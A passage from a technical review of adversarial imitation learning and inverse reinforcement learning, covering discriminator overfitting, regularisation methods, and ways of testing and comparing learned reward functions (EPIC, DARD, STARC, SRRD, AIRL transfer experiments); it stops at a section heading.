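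One partial remedy is to end the agent's training episodes before it has spent much time succeeding, so that success still distinguishes the expert from the agent. Żołna and colleagues stopped an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This was enough for the plain lifting task but not for the version with extra blocks. When they then tested the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations, it scored them below 0.5, classifying them as the agent's, although it scored the training demonstrations close to 1. The agent did much better when they started its training episodes from block positions in the demonstrations, for the same reason that seed levels work.

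The TRAIL method uses the first ten frames of each expert and agent episode as a control. Neither the expert nor the agent has done much of the task by then, so any difference between these frames is likely to be irrelevant to it. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training objective for them, which pushes the discriminator to unlearn the difference it was using.

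The next table gives the best scores in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Augmentation means randomly changing the images, for example by cropping them or altering their brightness.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | Same, no augmentation | TRAIL | Same, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 165 | 115 | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | 30 | 5 | 180 | 10 |

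With the extra blocks, TRAIL worked only when combined with augmentation. It needs frames in which the expert and the agent differ only in irrelevant ways, though it doesn't need a list of the irrelevant features.

Żołna and colleagues also tried the extreme case of giving every expert frame a fixed reward of 1 and every agent frame a fixed reward of 0. This reward doesn't measure how well the agent is doing, yet on the plain lifting task agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score. The agents' training data included the demonstrations, so they could learn from the expert's rewarded frames. Moderate success at imitation is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the task.

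A similar problem arises when humanoid robots learn from recorded human movements. Fitting these movements to a robot's body can leave its feet sliding across the floor or sinking into it. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a discriminator can use such errors to identify the expert data, because a simulated robot can't reproduce them however naturally it walks. They train a second policy to follow the recordings in the simulator and use its movements as the expert data, so both data sets obey the same physics. In their simulations, the discriminator no longer completely separated the two data sets early in training. However, the second policy, which the final robot never uses, took up about half of the 8,192 simulated environments in their training runs for real robots.

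In traffic simulation, the misleading cue can come from other cars. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives well while two of its neighbours collide. Such collisions are rare in the expert data, so the discriminator gives the well-driven car a low reward. The discriminator's scores became noisier as its input included more neighbours. Guo and colleagues instead score each car against the map and against one neighbour at a time, which leaves out interactions between the neighbours.

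### A discriminator that hardly discriminates

The discriminators described so far separated the data sets too well. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) report a case in which the discriminator was barely better than chance and the agent still played badly. Klask is a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs, and each tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL on a simulated version whose state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs.

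The agent mostly drifted to the centre and waited, even though the discriminator's results could in theory mean that the agent had become almost indistinguishable from the expert. The discriminator's accuracy was 55 to 60%, and its loss was about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing. In games against itself, the agent scored 0.116 goals per episode, and 20% of episodes ended with a peg in a goal, which is a mistake in Klask. The figures for a cloned policy were 0.102 goals and 16%.

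Sohm and colleagues then took expert states, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and recorded the discriminator's log-odds. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But a rank correlation measures only order, and the log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.50 to 0.52. With GAIL's formula, the reward per step would be 0.69 far from the ball and 0.74 next to it.

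Noise in training can easily hide a reward difference of 0.05, so a weak signal could explain the poor play. But a designer can rescale the reward before training, so a narrow range is not a problem in principle.

The policy optimiser may also have failed. The agent could command speeds of up to 1 metre per second and used the maximum on 99.65% of steps, while the expert never went above 0.2 metres per second. An agent that nearly always moves at full speed has not learned fine control, whatever its reward. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have distinguished the agent from the expert by speed alone, so they do not attribute the poor play to the narrow range.

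That suggestion doesn't fit well with the low accuracy. If the discriminator received the speeds unaltered, it could have labelled anything above 0.2 as the agent and been right almost every time, with accuracy far above 60%. More likely, the discriminator was underfitted and missed even this obvious difference. The training procedure may have contributed, because it froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's play exceeded 75%.

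Even a strong reward for staying close to the ball would be underfitted, because it leaves out where the ball should go. The expert's training had included a bonus for closeness, so the discriminator may have recovered this bonus rather than the aim of scoring goals. But the test varied only one distance, so it doesn't show what else the discriminator learned.

One trained policy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be to give the expert and the agent the same speed limit, rescale the frozen reward and train a new agent on it. If the new agent chased the ball without scoring, that would point to an underfitted reward. If it still drifted to the centre, that would suggest a problem with the optimiser.

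### Restricting the discriminator

More often, the discriminator is too accurate, and designers usually limit what it can compute. A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the loss that grows with the slope of the discriminator's output, for example λ‖∇f(x)‖², where f is the log-odds, x the input and λ the strength of the penalty. Small changes in the input then can't change the reward much. *Spectral normalisation* has a similar effect because it divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

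An *information bottleneck* limits how much information about the input reaches the discriminator's internal representation. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) used one to limit the discriminator's accuracy, and its agents learned skills, such as running, directly from video. Combining the bottleneck with AIRL also produced rewards that could train agents in new settings, but according to Tucker and colleagues, the AIRL experiments used only simple point-mass environments. The designer also has to choose how tight to make the bottleneck, and one that is too tight could remove information about the goal.

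In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks. They varied dozens of settings at random and estimated how well each choice would do if a designer tried about 13 combinations of the other settings. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, matching two standard methods from supervised learning: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

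On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any of these methods. Without them, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, so slow training may itself limit overfitting. Human demonstrations needed more regularisation and smaller discriminators than demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues suggest that human habits are easier to overfit. For example, people sometimes pause to think, and the human demonstrators could choose when to stop, whereas the agent's episodes had a fixed length.

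These findings contradict an earlier study that called gradient penalties necessary for agents that learn from stored experience. Orsini and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of only one combination of settings. The disagreement continues in *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), which reports that every adversarial method of this kind in its comparison still needed a gradient penalty, although its own method used spectral normalisation instead. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) also reports that spectral normalisation seemed to help, but does not test this rigorously.

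Results on games look quite different. Chirra and colleagues compared GAIL and DAIL under five settings on their simplified Atari games (0 is random play, 1 is the expert):

| Added to the discriminator | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |

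The method that worked best in the robot study gave GAIL its worst results here, and GAIL did best with no restriction. Chirra and colleagues took their settings from the robot study, so better tuning might change the ranking. Scores also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. With weight decay, GAIL scored 1.44 on one game and 0.34 on another.

Smoothing can also remove distinctions that matter. Guo and colleagues started from a cloned driving policy with a realism score of 0.7836. Further training with a standard discriminator lowered the score to 0.7674. Adding one of three gradient penalties raised it to between 0.7706 and 0.7776, still below the cloned policy. Their own discriminator, which hides the irrelevant interactions, reached 0.7889, but adding the same penalties reduced this to between 0.7840 and 0.7865. They explain that recognising collisions requires a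 sharp boundary because a near miss and a collision can look almost the same.

Żołna and colleagues argue that to reward lifting, the discriminator must be able to locate the red cube in the image, and that this ability also lets it memorise the positions of the other blocks. A general limit on the network can't prevent the memorising without also making it harder to locate the cube. In their tests, spectral normalisation improved GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks.

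Designers often combine several restrictions. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AIRL discriminator with spectral normalisation, dropout and limits on the size of each update, among other measures. It also replaces AIRL's cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss, which stops training the discriminator on examples it already classifies by a wide enough margin. This keeps the discriminator from overpowering the agent, but the argument that AIRL's f converges to the expert's advantage no longer applies, because it relies on cross-entropy.

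*Reusing the agent's past play* changes the discriminator's data instead of its network. It brought the gains on Catcher and Enduro, and should also help the discriminator keep recognising clumsy behaviour. Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest stores of past play. This is a drawback for AIRL because its discriminator contains the current policy's action probabilities, while the stored actions come from older policies. Orsini and colleagues found that including these probabilities significantly hurt performance, mainly with an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Like Tucker and colleagues, they scored only the policies trained alongside the discriminator.

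Sestini and colleagues combined replay with earlier checkpoints. They trained the new agent on a reward saved before the end of training, since the final one was more likely to be overfitted. Saving checkpoints adds almost no overhead, but an early reward may not yet capture the task. A low discriminator loss does not reliably identify the best checkpoint, because in MiniGrid the loss was lowest when the discriminator had memorised the levels.

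## Testing a learned reward on play it has not seen

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a reward is useful, so researchers test learned rewards on new data. The tests range from scoring a few demonstrations held out of training to training new agents in new environments. Stronger tests use play that is less like the demonstrations, but they take more work and usually need the true reward for comparison.

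### Likelihood of held-out demonstrations

The easiest test is to set aside some demonstrations, fit the reward to the rest, and compute how probable the held-out actions are under the policy that the reward implies. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it works for any task that people can demonstrate. If the held-out demonstrations are much less probable than the training ones, the reward has probably overfitted to the training demonstrations.

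The test can't distinguish between rewards in a noisy expert's feasible set, because they all imply the same policy in the training environment. Even the reward log π(a | s) scores as well as the true reward.

Held-out data from a different environment can distinguish such rewards. In the A, G and D example, suppose the expert gives one more demonstration after the buttons change places, and presses left. At a temperature of 1, the frozen shaped reward gives that press a probability of about 1 in 8,000. But this test requires an expert to act in the new environment, which a portable reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

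### Telling expert play from other play

A learned reward can also be tested as a classifier, by checking whether held-out expert play earns more reward than other play. Tucker et al. and Żołna et al. used a similar check to detect discriminators that had memorised the demonstrations they were trained on.

*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) applied the idea to rewards learned by comparing two diffusion models, one trained on ordinary behaviour and the other on expert behaviour. A diffusion model generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and at each step it outputs a direction in which to change the sample. Nuti and colleagues trained a reward network so that its gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, matched the difference between the two models' outputs. If both models were perfect, only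 one reward would fit, up to a constant.

In one experiment, Nuti and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion as the ordinary model and a version modified to avoid inappropriate images as the "expert". On data set aside for evaluation, the learned reward distinguished the two models' images with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, a ball rolled through mazes, either to random places or to one fixed goal. For 32 combinations of maze and goal, they trained a simple classifier on the predicted reward alone. It identified the goal-directed play with an average accuracy of 84%, ranging from 65% to 97%.

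The results of this test depend on the play used for comparison, since almost any reward can separate expert play from random play. The test also can't reveal that a reward relies on an irrelevant cue if all of the expert's recordings share that cue. For example, a reward for sliding feet would classify held-out human movements correctly if the feet slide in those recordings too.

Nuti and colleagues also have evidence that a learned reward can guide an agent better than a model trained only to tell two kinds of play apart. They trained an ordinary discriminator to distinguish the two data sets, then used it to steer a weak diffusion model on three simulated robots. The discriminator raised the average score only from 27.75 to 27.84, whereas the extracted reward raised it to 32.36. The gap was smaller with a stronger model that was not used to train the reward, where the discriminator raised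 the score from 71.4 to 75.7 and the reward raised it to 78.8.

### Predicting the score of better play

A more demanding test compares the total reward a learned function predicts for each episode of play with that episode's true score. The test can include episodes far better than any demonstration, and a new agent would have to play at that level to surpass the expert.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ran this test on a method called T-REX. It learns from mediocre demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. If the predicted totals for two plays are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second play is better is

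P = exp(R₂) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 1 and 2, for example, the probability that the second is ranked higher is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward to make the given rankings as likely as possible. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but it fits rankings poorly because it gives each ordering of a pair a probability of 0.5.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 plays by an agent at different stages of its training. Twelve plays provide only 66 pairs, so the researchers cut the plays into short clips and usually compared 6,000 pairs of clips. They also hid the score and the number of lives so the network could not read them off the screen. They then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it. The table gives the best of three training runs for each game.

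| Game | Best demonstration | New agent | Predicted and true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | agree well |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | agree well |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | agree well |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | agree well |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | agree well |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | agree less |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | agree less |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | agree less |

In the first five games, the predictions remained accurate for play much better than the best demonstration. In Pong, the reward overfitted and gave high values to long games that neither side clearly won. Better players in the demonstrations presumably took longer to lose, so a game's length was a good measure of quality among the demonstrations but not for play better than theirs.

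In Q\*bert, the learned reward correlated poorly with the game score, but the new agent still scored highly. It found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in no demonstration. A high score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the reward is accurate in general.

T-REX also failed on two of the five games for which it learned from human novices' demonstrations. The agent trained on the learned reward scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Brown and colleagues note that both games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. On a simulated ant, the trained agent travelled 7 units, compared with 55 in the best demonstration. Predicted and true returns also agreed less well for the ant than for two other robots.

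The correlation between returns can also be low when two rewards rank all policies identically. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a point moves along a line towards a target. It compares a reward for being at the target with a shaped version of it. The two rank all policies identically, but the correlation between their returns was only about 0.37. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, which lowered the correlation because the starting states varied between plays.

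The correlation test needs a true score for every play, which most human tasks don't have. People can rank plays instead, but they make mistakes. Brown and colleagues asked online workers which of two demonstrations was better, and the majority answer matched the true order 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. On Enduro, which had the lowest figure, even a perfect reward would have matched the majority answer on only 59% of the pairs. When T-REX learned from these answers, it still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games, but its Enduro score fell from 587 to almost zero.

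### Training new agents on the frozen reward

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of any fixed set of test plays. Once an agent starts to optimise a reward, its behaviour moves away from the test data, and the reward may be wrong in the states it reaches. The retraining test addresses this because optimising the learned reward leads a new agent to states where that reward is too high.

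Nuti and colleagues used their extracted rewards to retrain agents in the same mazes the rewards came from. Depending on the maze, these agents earned 65% to 82% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. This is much better than random play, which earned close to nothing, but the loss is larger than one might expect from the classification accuracy.

Retraining an agent in the same environment can't reveal errors in the learned reward that don't affect the agent's behaviour there. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. One favours a path along the middle row, and the other also puts a cliff beside that path. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, so retraining would not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the cliff reward is to take the top row, which loses 1 point but avoids the risk of losing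 4 in a fall.

Retraining in new environments is therefore the strongest of these tests, and the only one that can catch some bad rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, for example, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share a reward but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In a small example with two experts, they tried a grid of possible discount factors and found, for every pair, a reward that reproduced both experts' policies exactly. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on the paper's measure.

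With a third expert, a reward could reproduce all three policies only if the discount factors were the true ones. Yao and colleagues then tested two algorithms on three types of task each. Both algorithms learn the reward and the discount factors together. On new tasks, the average error was at most 0.04 in five of the six cases and 0.21 in the sixth.

Even this test only covers the environments that the experimenter tries, and each requires another training run. For most human tasks, the true reward is unknown, so the experimenter can't compute regret. They can sometimes count successes instead, as Finn and colleagues did when their robot poured almonds. A success rate leaves out anything else the person cared about, such as how much the robot spilled along the way.

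### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is available, one can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. The comparison has to ignore differences in scale and shaping, which don't affect the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for this purpose.

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

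C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average potential of a random state. Shaping changes the four terms by the following amounts:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γR(s′, A, S′) changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′).
- −R(s, A, S′) changes by −γm + Φ(s).
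- −γR(S, A, S′) changes by −γ²m + γm.

The changes add up to zero. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

The correlation doesn't depend on scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In the example with states A, G and D, the true reward is 1 for each step in G. With uniform sampling and γ = 0.9, its standard form is 0.6 for every transition that ends in G and −0.3 for every other transition. If the shaped reward uses the state where the agent actually arrives, it has exactly the same standard form, so the distance is 0. The frozen version assigns −9 to the left button in state A and 0 to everything else. Its standard form is different:

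| Transition | When it happens | True reward, standard form | Frozen reward, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right, to G | before the swap | 0.6 | 5.85 |
| A, left, to D | before the swap | −0.3 | −3.15 |
| A, right, to D | after the swap | −0.3 | 5.85 |
| A, left, to G | after the swap | 0.6 | −3.15 |

The better button is the same in both columns before the swap but differs after it. Over all 18 combinations of state, button and next state, the correlation is about 0.30 and the distance about 0.59. Both versions of the shaped reward rank all play correctly in the training environment, so retraining there could not have distinguished them.

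Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, even in environments with different dynamics. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the new agent often makes transitions that are rare in the chosen set. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it can be very loose. In the example, K is 18 and the bound is above 900, although an agent that starts in A can lose at most 9.

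### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, using data generated from the true reward. Two versions of AIRL learned from demonstrations, while the other two methods used more direct information, either reward labels or comparisons between plays. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved to block the old route. The last columns of the table give the policies' true return, averaged over nine runs.

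| Reward | EPIC, random play | EPIC, expert play | EPIC, mixed play | Same maze | Moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, unrestricted | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
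| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, only those close to the true reward produced good policies, and they did so in both mazes. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of a policy trained on the true reward, but training a new policy on either reward in the same maze did not produce a good one.

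Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward so that the test would miss its error. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches this spot and expert play almost never does, so the measured distance is tiny with either. Mixing the two kinds of play exposes the error, because the expert's actions move the point around the wall and the random ones make it wander. Any test that treats the reward as a black box has the same limitation, since it can only find errors in the transitions it checks.

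For tasks without a known true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards from different methods and placing more trust in large clusters, where several methods produced similar rewards. But methods that learned from the same demonstrations may share the same mistake. A benchmark's creators could instead use a large amount of human data to train a substitute for the true reward. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the substitute is within ε of its distance from the true reward.

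### Taking the dynamics into account

EPIC averages over all combinations of states, including impossible ones such as a jump from D to G. A neural network has never had a reason to output anything sensible for such transitions. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed a variant called DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

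In DARD, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The last term still combines S′ with S″, although the agent may not be able to move between them. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow each other in a loop whatever the agent does. Two rewards can both be 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, yet DARD gives them a positive distance.

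Their own family of distances, STARC, removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One version starts from any fixed policy π, such as pressing buttons at random, and replaces the reward with

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of π under that reward. This is the advantage of the action over π. The remaining steps divide each result by its overall size and measure the distance between the two.

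If π is random pressing in the A, G and D example, the true and frozen rewards both give an advantage of 4.5 to right and −4.5 to left in A before the swap, and 0 to everything else. Their STARC distance is 0, which is correct because they rank all policies the same way. After the swap, only the true reward's advantages change sign, so the distance becomes 2, the largest possible. The EPIC distance, calculated with uniform sampling, is 0.59 both before and after the swap because that calculation ignores the dynamics.

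The theoretical guarantee is also stronger. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy, and suppose the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × distance,

for a constant U that depends on the environment. Because this covers any two policies, it also applies when training stops before reaching the best one. There is a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks this way, the loss is at least L × (best J − worst J) × distance, with L another positive constant. A large distance therefore proves that the learned reward favours some harmful change in behaviour, though not that training would lead to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither guarantee. Its own bound depends on the size of the reward's numbers, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return.

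A comparison of 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards used 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Small choices mattered a great deal. For example, combining EPIC's standard form with a different measure of size and distance gave a correlation of only 0.052. Random rewards may differ from each other in ways that a learned reward does not differ from the true one.

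In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated from samples, and the errors can be large. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the experiment's five rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to rank rewards but not to show that any of them was close to the true one.

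### When most transitions are missing

Real data sets often contain only a small fraction of the possible transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC's usual estimate does not cancel shaping on such data, because it adds up the available rewards but divides by the number it would have with complete data.

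One demonstration of the problem used eight states and a constant reward of 1, and added random shaping to the reward 1,000 times. With complete data, EPIC's standard form was the same every time. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.8, and with 77% missing, it was 7.4.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, SRRD, averages over the transitions that the data actually contain and adds four further averages to cancel the leftover shaping. They prove that SRRD's worst-case error from shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, assuming that the data include nearly all moves that follow the dynamics. On a 20 × 20 grid, they compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped copy, for which the distance should be 0. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, SRRD gave distances much closer to 0 than EPIC, which did little better than a comparison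 that did not try to remove shaping.

They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of plays, based only on a reward learned from those plays. This test doesn't need the true reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, though the gains were often modest. With AIRL rewards on a set of robot manipulation tasks, the accuracy was 91.8% for SRRD, 87.1% for EPIC and 85.9% with no correction for shaping. Recognising an agent is easier than predicting regret, since a reward can reflect an agent's habits without capturing its goal.

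### Inspecting the reward

A designer can also look for states where the reward is unexpectedly high or low. If the reward is a table or covers a small grid, the designer can check every entry. Yao and colleagues traced their one error of 0.21 to a wrong reward for a single state. Nuti and colleagues drew heatmaps of their maze rewards and found that the peak was at the true goal in 78% of cases.

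For images, Brown and colleagues covered one 3 × 3 patch of the screen at a time with the background colour and measured how much the predicted reward changed. They also searched for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Space Invaders, the highest-reward frame showed all the aliens destroyed, which had never happened in a demonstration. This is direct evidence that the reward extrapolated in the right direction. The reward depended on the protective barriers but not on the position of the player's ship, so it may have missed something that matters in the game.

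A learned reward can look plausible in pictures without being useful. In Hero, the frame with the lowest reward sensibly showed the player being killed by their own bomb, but the new agent scored 0. In Pong, the reward depended mainly on the ball, and the map didn't show its preference for long games. A map shows which parts of one frame affect the reward, but this error only appears when rewards are added up over a whole game. Varying one feature at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did with the distance between the peg and the ball, has a similar limitation.

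## Reusing a reward when the dynamics change

A reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in one environment can lead to the wrong behaviour in another where the same actions have different effects. This happened with the shaped reward in the example with states A, G and D when the buttons changed places. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* for a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under each of them. AIRL has a state-only version because of two theorems they proved about such rewards.

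### Two theorems on state-only rewards

Both theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state. Under the first theorem, a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and exactly explains a noisy expert's policy. The training environment must satisfy the *decomposability condition*, which AIRL's split reward also requires. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states.

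The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward r′ and the true reward r can differ only by potential shaping:

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s),

where f is an unknown function of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping term must be the same for every action in s. If each action leads to one definite state, f must therefore have the same value in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. The links extend this equality from state to state until f is constant everywhere, and then r′ differs from r only by a constant.

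The example with A, G and D fails the condition because no action leads to A. A state-only reward could have any value at A without changing the expert's behaviour. That value would matter in a new environment where the agent could return to A.

The proof has a gap when the dynamics are random, because then only the *average* of f has to be the same after every action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a game that shows this gap, although the paper uses it to make a different point. The game has two states and two buttons. Whatever the current state and whichever button is pressed, the next state is state 0 with probability 75% and state 1 with probability 25%. All the states are linked. An expert who wants to be in state 1 presses buttons at random, and so does one who wants to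 be in state 0. A state-only reward with the wrong sign therefore explains the expert perfectly, but it would send a new agent to the wrong state if the buttons worked. With random dynamics, the theorem also needs the assumption that the actions differ enough in their effects.

The second theorem is a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can't depend on the action or the next state. The proof uses an example much like the swapped buttons. Action-dependent rewards can still transfer in some cases. If the true reward includes a penalty for some actions, it depends on the action and is still correct under any dynamics.

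### Random problems, a maze and an ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one state earned 1 point. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the unrestricted version learned a shaped reward. The gap in the proof did not affect this result because the actions had different effects. For f to have the same average after all four actions, it must satisfy three equations per state, or 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and in general only a constant f does.

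In the next test, a point had to go around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the last test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020), this made the disabled joints about 150 times harder to move.

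New policies were trained on the frozen rewards in the changed environments. For comparison, a GAIL policy was run in the same environments without further training. The table gives the average true return over five runs.

| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trained on AIRL's unrestricted reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
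| Trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy from the original environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the new agent trained on AIRL's unrestricted reward tried to follow the old route, which the wall now blocked, and did no better than the copied policy. The state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true one. GAN-GCL also failed, but this is little evidence about state-only rewards, because the method had already done badly in the original environments.

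On the ant, only AIRL's state-only reward produced forward movement. The original ant ran sideways, whereas the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that was not in any demonstration. It scored only 41% of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. Even 315.5 is well below what the disabled ant can achieve, since it scored 1,089 when Arnob trained it on the true reward with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

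### The price of ignoring actions

A state-only reward can't penalise an action itself. Suppose the corridor game gets a second "right" button, with the same effect as the first but a penalty of 0.1 points per press. The expert never uses it. Both buttons lead to the same square, so the state-only reward and the shaping terms are the same for both. An agent with a bonus for randomness would therefore use the penalised button for half its moves to the right. The reward is underfitted, so more demonstrations would not help.

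The scores in the original environments are consistent with this problem. On HalfCheetah, AIRL's state-only version scored about half as much as the unrestricted one. But random actions scored −988.4, so the state-only score was still about two thirds of the way from random play to the expert. The next table rescales the scores on all four benchmarks so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

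| Task | Unrestricted reward | State-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Swimmer | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.67 |

The state-only version did worse on every task, though only slightly on two of them. The dynamics did not change in these tests, so transfer can't explain the difference. The loss could be even larger when the reward is reused. In a robot task, pushing harder usually leads to a different next state, so AIRL's shaping network can learn part of the penalty for effort during training, but the designer discards this network before reusing the reward.

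But underfitting may not be the whole explanation for HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues used only a linear function for the reward part of their discriminator, which may have missed some of the goal even where actions didn't matter. Later methods lost little or nothing by ignoring actions. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) compared state-only and unrestricted rewards on simulated robots. On one task, the state-only reward scored between 4,473 and 4,670 in three settings, and the unrestricted one between 4,087 and 4,417. On another, the two scored about the same.

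Arnob got his best imitation from a state-only reward. His version of AIRL is *off-policy*, meaning that it also learns from stored actions of earlier policies, and it trains the agent directly on the reward part without the shaping terms. He chose this combination of reward and update rule because it did far better than three others on the ant, in a comparison with one random seed. His method then matched or beat a strong adversarial method on four standard robots. These robots are an easy test for state-only rewards, though, because the main aim is to move forwards, which such a reward can express.

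### Repeating the transfer tests
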